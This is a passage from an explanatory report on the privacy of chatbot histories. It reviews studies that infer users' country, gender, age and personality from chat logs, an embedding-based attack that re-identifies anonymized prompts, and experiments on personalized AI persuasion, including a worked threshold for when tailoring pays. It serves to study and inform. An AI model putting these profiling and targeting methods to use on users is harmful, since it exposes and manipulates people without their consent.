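To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete the note, the chat and every other source that contains it. If a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from any chats that remain. Since August 2026, users have been able to let temporary chats use memory, but these chats still add nothing to it.

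These controls only help people who know about them. Of the 20 participants in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 15 knew that ChatGPT could carry information between conversations, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. The 14 who had saved memories to review generally found them accurate, though several saw outdated notes or details from one-off conversations that meant little to them. One was alarmed that ChatGPT had saved their date of birth.

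## Guessing personality and background from donated chat histories

ChatGPT's saved notes mostly condense what users have told it. A profile can also include guesses about things the user never mentioned, such as their age or how outgoing they are. In 2026 two research teams tested such guesses by having a model make them from donated ChatGPT histories and comparing its answers with the donors' own.

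### Personality

At ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, analyzed 62,090 chats from 668 people. The donors lived in the United States and Britain, according to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, and each took a standard test of the "Big Five", the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality:

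- Extraversion is how outgoing someone is.
- Agreeableness is how cooperative they are.
- Conscientiousness is how organized and disciplined they are.
- Emotional stability is how calmly they take stress. Psychologists also measure it in reverse, as neuroticism.
- Openness is how curious they are about new ideas and experiences.

The team further trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on chats paired with the users' test results. For each trait, the model then sorted users into one of three groups, such as low, medium or high. If the groups are the same size, random guessing is right a third of the time. If one group is larger, a model can beat that rate without using the chats by always choosing the largest group.

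The model did best on extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where its accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. That would mean 48% accuracy if the baseline were 33%, or about 60% if it were 42%. Desmarais puts the highest accuracy in the study at 61%. Cögendez and colleagues say their models beat random guessing "in multiple cases", which implies that in others they did not.

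News reports disagree about which traits were easiest to guess. Desmarais lists agreeableness and emotional stability, and says the model struggled with conscientiousness. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism, and adds that chats about religion revealed conscientiousness. Part of the disagreement is only in wording, since neuroticism and emotional stability are the same scale. The rest may come from confusing raw accuracy with improvement over the baseline. If most donors scored as fairly agreeable, a model could guess agreeableness correctly most of the time while getting little information from the chats. Both reports say longer histories gave better guesses.

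A model like this would be of little use for determining whether a particular user is an extravert. According to Desmarais, the researchers consider the risk to individuals small but see "major risks at large scale". A campaign that sends millions of messages could benefit from guesses only slightly better than chance, provided that matching a message to someone's personality makes it more persuasive.

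An operator can also tell a chatbot to ask questions that reveal more than users would volunteer. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), Peters and colleagues had a chatbot running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, talk to people and estimate their Big Five personality scores. When they instructed it to draw out personality, its estimates correlated with the test scores at 0.443 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This accounts for about a fifth of the differences between people's scores. GPT-4 is long outdated, but the method would still work because the operator writes the chatbot's instructions.

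Studies of other kinds of text have had mixed results. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They concluded that the models were not yet good enough for careful psychological use. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that widely available models predicted people's personality from their own words at least as accurately as the people closest to them did. Both findings can be true, because friends and relatives often misjudge people too, so a model can match them and still not be accurate enough for clinical use.

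### Country, gender and age

Zaman and Garimella used the ETH team's 20 categories of personal information to sort their donors' messages, and also tried to guess plainer facts about the donors. They excluded donors with ten messages or fewer, which left 1,057 people: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan.

The researchers first had Llama 3.3 70B remove every message in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or background. For example, it was meant to remove "As a 25 year old woman, what should I do?" but keep "How do I pay my loan?" The same model then read the remaining messages, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and guessed the user's country, gender and age bracket.

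The main results are F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that the model finds. The model labelled 237 people as women, of whom 181 were women, so its precision was 76%. Those 181 were among 360 women in the donor group, so its recall was 50%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.61 for women. The score for men was 0.84, and the average for gender, weighted by the number of women and men, was 0.76.

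| Fact guessed | F1, Llama 3.3 70B | F1, statistical model | F1, always naming the largest group | Guessed correctly | Correct if always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 52% | 40% |

The country result is by far the strongest, though its F1 score is slightly inflated. Many of the wrong answers named a country outside the four, usually the United States, so they did not count as false alarms for India, Nigeria, Brazil or Pakistan. The gender result is more modest than it sounds, because always answering "male" would have been right for 66% of these donors. For age, the language model barely beat a conventional statistical model that used word frequencies, writing style and topics. But the researchers had to train the statistical model on donors whose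 ages they knew, while Llama needed no examples. Somebody who stole a single log could use a free model to make the same guesses about its owner.

The researchers also measured how much of a history the model needed, by giving it the earliest 5% of messages, then 10%, and so on. From the first 5%, it guessed 59% of countries, 73% of genders and 43% of age brackets correctly. The donors averaged roughly a thousand messages each, so 5% is about 50 messages. Reading the other 95% raised its accuracy on gender by only three percentage points.

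When the model ended up with the right country or gender, it had typically settled on that answer after the first 5% of the chat history. It took a median of 70% of the history to settle on the correct age. These medians exclude the many people whom the model never got right.

### Whom the model got wrong

The model correctly identified only half of the 360 women as women. It classified 165 as men and gave no usable answer for about 14. By contrast, it classified only 56 of the 697 men as women. Giving the model more text hardly helped, as it identified 46% of the women from a quarter of their messages and 50% from all of them. It put none of the 59 donors aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

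It also got 89 of the 190 Pakistanis and 51 of the 206 Nigerians wrong. Only some of these 140 errors can have come from taking people for Americans or Britons, the mistake Zaman and Garimella emphasize, because by their own counts the model answered "United States" or "United Kingdom" 113 times in all. Its precision for India implies that it also labelled about 60 people from the other three countries as Indian, many of them probably Pakistani.

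To find out where the errors came from, the researchers read 600 of the model's explanations and found four stereotypes:

| What the user's messages contained | What the model inferred | Whom this misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, engineering, cybersecurity, finance | A man | Women in technical work |
| Advanced technical skill | Someone in the US or UK | Nigerian and Pakistani technology workers |
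| Fluent English without local slang or currency | Someone in the US | Fluent English speakers elsewhere |
| Modern software, informal language | A young person | Older people comfortable with technology |

The model's errors fit the explanations it gave, although a model's explanation is not always a reliable account of what produced its answer. The model misjudged women far more often than men, and its accuracy fell steadily with age: it was 69% for people aged 18 to 24 and 35% for those aged 35 to 44. Brazilians were easier to identify because most wrote in Portuguese, which outweighed any stereotype about technology. But accuracy for Brazilians fell from 94% after a quarter of their messages to 81% after all of them, so a longer log does not always produce a more accurate profile.

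These errors give some people a little accidental privacy. A 50-year-old Pakistani woman who writes software is harder to profile than a young man in the same job. But she cannot rely on this, and a wrong profile can harm her. Zaman and Garimella worry about advertising systems that use such guesses to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. A wrong profile can also hurt the persuader, since an argument written for a young American man may not convince her.

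The donors were younger, more fluent in English and more comfortable with technology than most people in their countries. Zaman and Garimella think this may have made them easier to profile than the general population. The gender data came from the recruitment website, which offered only two options, so the study can't show how the model would treat people who fit neither.

### Chats against searches and videos

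Zaman and Garimella's comparison with the Google and YouTube histories of 212 Indian donors used the same test, with religion, education, income and voting preference added. The F1 scores for all four sources were as follows:

| Fact guessed | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | Google searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
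| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The gender scores are high in large part because the sample had only 38 women. The difference between ChatGPT and Google on gender amounts to about three of these women. The model could not identify any of the 18 donors aged 45 or over from any of the four sources.

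YouTube searches did best on religion because people look up particular prayers and rituals. Income was harder to guess from any source. Well-off people mostly search for the same ordinary things as everyone else, while students look up expensive products and business courses they can't yet afford. Watched videos were the weakest source for five of the six facts, perhaps because people also watch whatever a site plays next, or share an account with family.

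The model also needed a smaller share of a search history than of a chat history to guess correctly. For gender, it needed an average of 7% of a YouTube search history and 12% of a ChatGPT history. Chats cover more subjects, so the useful clues are further apart. A company with both kinds of history could combine them. Google, for example, runs a search engine, YouTube and a chatbot.

### From a description to a choice

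Age brackets and trait scores are crude summaries, but a language model can also write a plain-language description of a person that another model can use directly. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) did this with participants' own ChatGPT histories. It used at most 100 recent conversations per person and four messages from each, and searched across conversations for recurring themes. The results fell into six groups: identity (including health), personality and values, interests, habits, relationships, and goals. The researchers limited the number of conversations because processing an entire history during a study session would have taken too long and cost too much. An operator working in the background would be under less time pressure.

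"The Basic B**** Effect" (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a description based on a person's chat history helps a model choose as that person would. The study's 348 participants uploaded their ChatGPT histories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote a 20-line description of each person from the messages they had typed. The participants then chose 10 to 15 films from a catalog of 150, and did the same with books and podcasts. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, chose the same number of items for each participant, once with the description and once without it.

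Matz and colleagues compared how unusual and how varied the choices were, rather than comparing them title by title. Without a description, the model picked much more popular items than people picked for themselves, while with one it picked slightly more obscure items than they did. The description changed the model's choices a great deal, but people with unusual or wide-ranging tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual or wide-ranging selections.

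The model's selections tracked individual differences much better when the researchers gave it a list of what the person had already chosen in the same category, especially when it chose everything at once. A dozen films that someone has picked seem to be better evidence of how adventurous their taste in films is than months of conversations on other subjects. For the same reason, an advertiser might reasonably prefer a shopping history to a chat log.

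The researchers also used the descriptions to reorder the catalog for some participants, putting the items that should suit them best at the top. These participants could still browse the whole catalog and choose for themselves. The reordering did not significantly change how varied their choices were. Their choices were slightly more popular than those of people who saw a random order, but not significantly more or less popular than those of people who saw an order meant for a general audience.

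### Would newer models do better?

Both main studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026. RoBERTa-base is tiny by current standards and processes only a few hundred words at a time, so it cannot compare remarks a user made months apart. Llama 3.3 70B can process much more text, but it dates from 2024.

Zaman and Garimella's preparatory tests provide some evidence that stronger models guess better. They tried four freely downloadable models on 100 guesses per fact. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), got 68% of countries, 62% of genders and 38% of age brackets right. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, got 83%, 76% and 51%. The two models in between ranked in order of size. A hundred guesses is a small sample, but the improvement was similar on all three facts.

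A more recent study, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026), used only one conversation per person. The researchers took the details of 240 people from a US health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, play each of them talking to a chatbot about a difficult time, with instructions to write casually, treat personal details as private and keep sensitive matters vague. Another model then read only the conversation and tried to recover 21 facts about the person, including age, occupation, region, severity of depression and use of medication.

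It could recover 33% to 41% of a profile from one conversation, or about seven to nine facts. When it guessed, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because three guesses are likely to include the right answer by chance when a question has only a few possible answers. All but one of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and 45% exposed all six facts that the researchers considered most sensitive. The amount exposed varied little with the length of the conversation or the severity of the person's distress.

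A conversation about mental health unsurprisingly reveals something about the user's mental health. The number of other facts recovered is more worrying, but it comes from invented conversations. Wang and colleagues found that these disclosed about as much overall as real counselling transcripts. Still, a model asked to play a 60-year-old farmer may drop more obvious hints than a real farmer would, and another model may be unusually good at picking them up. The study therefore can't show whether newer models still mistake women engineers for men, because testing that would require real people who defy the stereotype.

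On present evidence, models can often infer a user's country from an ordinary chat log, but they can infer gender mainly when the user is a man, and the log offers only weak clues to age and personality. Stronger models will probably do better, at least for people who write a lot. Basic facts such as country and gender are the least useful inferences for the chatbot's operator, which can often get them from the user's account, payment details or internet address. They are more useful to someone who has the text without the account, as researchers, litigants and some data buyers do.

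### Why removing names is not enough

In Zaman and Garimella's study at Rutgers University, the de-identified chats still contained many clues the model could use. It based its guesses on details spread over hundreds of messages, including a user's language, spelling, currency, software and upcoming exams, so no single message had to be revealing. Filtering out all of these clues would leave little worth reading in the chats.

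The Rutgers filter was also imperfect. It checked each message separately, and the software that flagged names and places worked only on English text. Some of the correct country guesses may therefore have come from obvious clues that a stricter filter would have caught. But the filter used the same 70-billion-parameter model that later made the guesses, so it was a serious attempt, and many organizations that share text would do no better.

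In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot company could go beyond guessing a user's country and identify the person. They studied services that pass a user's messages to the company without the user's name or internet address. If the company already has older chats from the same person under their real name, it could look for the known user whose chats most resemble the anonymous ones.

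The researchers used two collections of real conversations, from which the publishers had already removed the personal details they detected. WildChat holds ordinary chats with OpenAI's models, and SWE-Chat holds conversations between programmers and AI coding tools. The researchers treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and the rest as the company's named records. A Google model, Gemini Embedding 2, turned each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers, giving similar lists to conversations with similar content and wording. The attack assigned each anonymous conversation to the author of the closest named one, or to nobody if none was close enough.

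The attack correctly matched 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers to at least one of their anonymous conversations. It did so for at most 10% of ordinary WildChat users, who were tested in groups of roughly 500 to 1,500. In both cases, the researchers made the attack strict enough to wrongly match no more than 10% of the people who had no named records. Programmers are probably easier to match because they return to the same project day after day. They were easier to match even though the researchers had also removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names.

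Ten percent is high for conversations with a median length of 45 words, but the matches would be hard to act on. If half of the anonymous users had no named records, about as many matches would be wrong as right, and a blackmailer or police officer could not tell them apart without other evidence. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers had to identify WildChat users by their internet address and browser settings, which made some people appear to be several users.

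Pham and colleagues tested two tools for rewriting the messages. One gives every message the same formal style, and the other replaces names with placeholders and removes emoji, odd capitalization and catchphrases. Neither meaningfully reduced the number of people the attack identified. Changing the style leaves the subject of a conversation in place, and users have to include the subject to get a useful answer.

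Removing names still stops a casual reader from recognizing a neighbor, and it makes blackmail much harder, because a blackmailer can't use a secret against someone they can't find. It does little against anyone who wants to sort strangers into groups for tailored messages, or who already has text by the same people with their names attached. Zaman and Garimella recommend that anyone sharing chat logs also control who can open them and bind the recipients by contract not to profile or re-identify the users. The court orders binding the newspapers probably do more than the removal of names to protect the users whose 20 million chats OpenAI had to hand over.

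## GPT-4 in debates with people whose details it was given

In the experiment most often cited as proof that knowing things about people makes them easier to convince, volunteers debated GPT-4, which in some debates was given a few facts about them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 with those facts was clearly more persuasive than a human opponent. It is much less certain that the facts made the difference, and in September 2026 the researchers withdrew their claim to have shown this.

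### The debates

The team recruited 900 people in the United States between December 2023 and April 2024 and ran 600 debates. Participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The software then paired each of them at random with another participant or with GPT-4, and assigned them a proposition and a side to argue, whatever they believed. In half the debates, the opponent could see these details about the participant. The team instructed GPT-4 to "astutely use this information to craft arguments" likely to persuade that person.

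The two sides had four minutes to make their case, three to respond to each other and three to conclude. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, as the researchers had instructed. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before they knew which side they would argue, and again after the debate. Any movement toward the opponent's side counted as persuasion.

The 30 propositions came from American politics and social life, and the researchers sorted them into three groups of ten by how strongly a separate sample of people felt about them. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives examples. Keeping the penny in circulation was a low-strength topic, using animals in research was medium, and considering race in college admissions was high. Two kinds of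 opponent, with or without the participant's details, and three levels of opinion strength made 12 combinations, and the team ran 50 debates for each.

### What the 81.2% measures

People who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts about them had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human who didn't have the facts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if 30 out of 100 people agreed with a human opponent after a debate, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Odds 81.2% higher would be 0.78, or about 44 people out of 100, which is 14 more than with the human opponent.

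Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a percentage of comparisons. Each comparison pairs someone who debated GPT-4 with someone who debated a human, leaving out pairs in which the two opponents were equally persuasive. GPT-4 is the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the remaining pairs, calculated from the experiment's odds of 1.812 to 1 (1.812 / 2.812). If GPT-4 were no better than a human, the figure would be 50%. Gizmodo reported that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive" than humans, which is a different claim. The figure is also not GPT-4's success rate across all its debates, because it leaves out ties.

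A simpler analysis put GPT-4's advantage over humans at 0.36 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Much of the gap comes from how badly the human debaters did. In the 2024 version, which covered 820 people, those who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's view. Those who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details moved 0.14 points toward its view, or about 3.5 points out of 100. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, since they wrote out their own arguments before reading their opponent's. People who ask a chatbot for advice have usually not just written a case against its advice, so the same arguments might move them more.

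### GPT-4 with the facts and without them

The 81.2% figure reflects two changes at once, because GPT-4 replaced the human and the opponent also received the facts. The last row of this table isolates the effect of the facts:

| Comparison | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the facts, against humans without them | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
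| GPT-4 without the facts, against humans without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Humans with the facts, against humans without them | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 with the facts, against GPT-4 without them | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 0.07 |

The first two rows are not enough to show that the facts mattered. GPT-4 clearly beat humans when it had the facts and didn't clearly beat them when it lacked them, but the result without the facts is very uncertain, and its interval reaches almost as high as 81.2%. GPT-4 might have been a good deal better than humans even without the facts, in which case they added less than the two rows suggest.

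The direct comparison was inconclusive. A P value of 0.07 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the facts had no effect, and the conventional cutoff is 5%. Converted in the same way as the 64.4%, the result is that GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive in about 60% of untied pairs, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no effect to more than a doubling of the odds. The best single guess is still that the facts helped, but the experiment, with 150 people debating each version of GPT-4, was too small for a more precise estimate.

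The original article, like the 2024 version, reported a P value of 0.04 for this comparison and concluded that GPT-4 with the facts strongly outperformed GPT-4 without them. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) attributed that P value to a calculation error. They now urge caution in crediting the advantage to personalization rather than to GPT-4's general ability to persuade.

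By then the claim had spread. A survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), and a later study, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), both reported that personal information significantly improved GPT-4's success, as the researchers themselves had.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, went further than the original article. They wrote that "personalization increases persuasion odds by 81.2%", which attributes the whole gap between GPT-4 and humans to the personal details. Elsewhere they called it an 81.2% rise in the probability of persuasion, which is much larger than the same rise in odds. They used the figure to choose the sample size for their own experiment, in which 835 people read texts on ten political issues. The texts that GPT-4 had tailored to their profiles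 changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. No group read untailored texts by GPT-4, so the experiment can't show what the tailoring added, but this result would be surprising if personalization alone produced an 81% gain.

### What else the debates suggest

If the facts did help, they probably did so by changing which arguments GPT-4 chose. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4's texts with the facts and without them. Either way, GPT-4 relied on logic and factual knowledge, while the human debaters told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent. In a debate on school uniforms, for example, GPT-4 might talk about the cost of clothes to an unemployed opponent and about discipline to a conservative one, in the same tone. An opponent would find this kind of tailoring hard to notice.

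Human debaters who could see their opponent's details did no better than those who couldn't. They had only a few minutes to read the details and work out how to use them, a disadvantage GPT-4 did not share. Professional campaigners with an afternoon to prepare might do much better, but the study included none.

The experiment does not settle whether strong opinions protect people from persuasion. When GPT-4 had its opponents' details, it clearly beat humans on topics where opinions were weak or moderate. Where opinions were strong, its advantage was 64.2%, but the interval ran from −14.7% to +216.1%. The team's original planned analysis, which left out the humans who had their opponents' details, found a significant advantage at all three levels.

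About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that their opponent was an AI. Their reactions are relevant to chatbots, whose users normally know they are talking to an AI. Participants who believed they were facing an AI had 37.4% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate. Perhaps people find it easier to concede a point to an AI than to a person, or perhaps they took good arguments as a sign of an AI. The study can't separate these explanations, but it gives no reason to think that recognizing an AI makes people resist it.

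A chat log contains far more than the six facts that participants in the debates entered in a form. Salvi and colleagues expected stronger effects from personality traits and moral values, and they gave GPT-4 only a very simple instruction. Their results may therefore understate what a current model could do with a log. The small gain from personalization in the much larger UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues is evidence against this. Also, GPT-4 almost always had the right facts because participants supplied them, while a model that infers a profile from a chat log will sometimes get the person wrong.

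### Charity appeals for the right and the wrong person

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested what happens when the profile is wrong. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six short social media posts asking for donations to real cancer research charities. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. They also rated how persuasive each post was and could like or dislike it.

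Humans had written half the posts and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the other half. Some posts were generic, and the rest were each tailored to one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, political leaning and religiosity. Each participant saw posts meant for their own group and posts meant for people who differed from them on all four traits. For example, an older, religious, conservative man would also see a post written for young, nonreligious, left-leaning women.

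In the first experiment, posts for the right group raised no more money than generic ones. In the second they did, bringing in 13.7% of the bonus per post against 11.1%. That is a relative increase of almost a quarter, although it amounts to about a quarter of a cent. The second experiment gave these results:

| Measure | Right group | Generic | Wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus donated per post, all posts | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
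| Persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts, from 1 to 7 | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Reaction to GPT-4.5's posts, from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

In both experiments, appeals written for the wrong group raised less money than appeals written for the right group. Caffier and colleagues also conclude that appeals for the wrong group did worse than generic ones, but this depends on the measure. For donations, the difference in the first experiment was small enough to be chance (P = 0.11), and there was almost no difference in the second. For ratings and likes, GPT-4.5's posts for the wrong group did clearly worse than its generic posts in both experiments. People seem to dislike an appeal that is plainly meant for somebody else, but in these experiments they didn't clearly give less to it than to a generic one.

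The mismatch made no clear difference to the persuasiveness ratings of human-written posts. GPT-4.5 may have tailored its posts more heavily, making the mismatch obvious to readers outside the intended group. A persuader could reduce this risk by tailoring lightly, though that might also reduce the benefit when the profile is right.

It is unclear why correct tailoring raised donations in only one of the experiments. The researchers point to the change in human writers. In the first experiment, 16 students trained in behavioral science wrote for all kinds of groups. In the second, 164 ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. But this can't explain any change in the results for GPT-4.5, because the second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first. For those posts alone, the advantage of correct tailoring over generic appeals was far from significant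 in the first experiment (P = 0.77) and narrowly missed significance in the second (P = 0.06). Some of the difference between the experiments may be due to chance.

Who wrote the post mattered about as much as whether it was tailored. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's posts brought in an average of 13.3% of the bonus and the human-written ones 10.5%. A charity would have little reason to improve its donor data before its writing. The researchers provided the money, and participants saw all six appeals on one page, where a badly targeted post may stand out more than it would among unrelated posts.

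### How accurate a profile has to be

An uncertain profile is worth using only if the expected gain from a correct match exceeds the expected loss from a wrong one. Suppose a tailored message is *g* points more persuasive than a generic one when the profile is right and *m* points less persuasive when it is wrong. If the profile is right with probability *p*, the average gain from tailoring is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*m*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *m* / (*g* + *m*).

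Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct match adds 2 points and a wrong one subtracts 3. The threshold is then 3 / (2 + 3), or 60%. The persuader gains 1 point on average if the profile is right 80% of the time, and loses half a point if it is right 50% of the time. The free model that guessed gender correctly for 76% of ChatGPT users would meet this threshold for gender but not for age bracket, where its accuracy was 52%.

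In the donation experiments, the accuracy threshold for tailoring depends heavily on what the persuader wants. In the second experiment, correct tailoring raised donations by 2.6 percentage points and wrong tailoring lowered them by about 0.1, so the threshold is roughly 4%. A fundraiser who cared only about money could use very inaccurate data and still raise more. But in the persuasiveness ratings of GPT-4.5's posts, correct tailoring added nothing and wrong tailoring lowered the score by 0.39 points, so no profile would be accurate enough to justify tailoring. These are rough estimates from small effects. Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to use generic appeals when they doubt their data, which makes sense for a charity that wants people to keep liking it.

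Real profiles are often only partly right. If a model guesses four details with 80% accuracy each, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right for 41% of people and all four wrong for only about 0.2%. For most of the rest, it gets one or two wrong. The donation experiments compared perfect matches with nearly complete mismatches, so they probably overstate how much an ordinary error weakens an appeal. An appeal that gets someone's age wrong but their religion and politics right might still work better than a generic one.

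A persuader can also tailor messages only for the people it is sure about. Suppose, with the same invented gains and losses, that a profile is 90% likely to be right for half the audience and 50% likely to be right for the other half. Tailoring messages for everyone gains an average of 0.5 points per person. Tailoring them only for the first half and sending the others a generic message gains an average of 0.75.

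Chat logs make personalized persuasion easier, because users state many details outright and the persuader can ignore any it would have to guess. A chatbot can also recover from a mistake, which a social media post can't. If it assumes that a user has children and the user corrects it, it can drop the subject and try another argument, so the wrong guess does less harm to its case. The correction also gives it an accurate detail to use later.

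## The UK experiments in which personalization added little

Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to determine how much access to personal details made the model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this effect on a far larger scale in Britain. Giving chatbots personal information about users made them more persuasive by 0.43 percentage points, on top of the 8.5 points they achieved without it. In the same experiments, training a model on tens of thousands of other people's conversations sometimes added several times as much.

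### Three experiments on 707 political positions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran the experiments with several universities between December 2024 and May 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, mistake the number of responses for the number of people when they write of nearly 77,000 participants.

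Each participant received one of 707 political positions, on subjects such as immigration, housing and healthcare. They rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 and wrote a short explanation of their view. Most then talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for the position. The models ranged from tiny free ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in early 2025. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still get their basic fee, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

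### Three ways of supplying personal data

In the first experiment, the researchers added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. In the second, they trained some models further on past conversations, about half of which came with personal information. This consisted of the participant's rating, explanation, age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and view of how much the issue mattered. In the second and third experiments, they also gave this information to a separate model that chose among the chatbot's draft replies.

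The gain of 0.43 points is the average across all three methods, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. The sample was large enough to show that personal information helped, but only slightly.

For a campaign holding a million of these conversations, personalizing them would add about as much total opinion change as holding 50,000 more without personal data (0.43 / 8.5 is roughly 5%). An operator that already stores the data might use it anyway, since this only requires adding a few lines to a model's instructions.

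The personal information included people's own explanations of why they opposed a policy, which should help a persuader more than most of what a chat log contains. The chatbots in the comparison group lacked this information, but they could read whatever the participant typed during the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure the added value of knowing about a person beforehand, beyond what that person reveals in nine minutes of argument.

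### Why tailoring may have so little to add

Tailoring can help only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that argument A moves half an audience 10 points and argument B moves them 8, while the other half responds the opposite way. Giving everyone A moves the audience 9 points on average. Giving each person the better argument moves it 10, so a perfect profile adds 1 point. A profile that is right 70% of the time adds only 0.4, because 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4.

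Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people probably differ little in how they respond to political messages. Choosing the right message in advance also matters less for a chatbot than for a leaflet, since a chatbot can try one message and then another in the same conversation.

The researchers also tested two other ways of adapting to the listener. They randomly assigned each model one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to draw out the participant's views before arguing (deep canvassing), or to connect the position to the participant's moral values (moral reframing), were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Human canvassers may be better at these techniques, which depend partly on the listener feeling understood.

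### What raised persuasion more

Several other changes made a larger difference:

| Change | Gain in percentage points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Ten times the computing power used to train the model | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| A reward model choosing replies, freely downloadable models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
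| A reward model choosing replies, leading commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |

These gains come from different groups of models, so small differences between rows mean little. The figure for computing power is also less certain than it looks. It holds among models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies trained for conversation with their own methods, the estimated gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

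Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, seems to explain why size predicted persuasiveness so poorly among the commercial models. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed.

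The gain from asking for facts may not carry over to newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same instruction in an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 people. They measured the share of participants who supported the chatbot's side afterward. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, the instruction to use facts raised that share by 19.6 points, and a plain instruction to persuade raised it by 21.0. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. Averaged over both issues, GPT-4.1 raised the share by 12.7 points when told to use facts and by 17.1 when simply told to persuade, while Claude, Gemini and Grok did slightly better when told to use facts. Newer models may supply plenty of facts without being asked, though this wouldn't explain why the instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

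### A reward model built from other people's conversations

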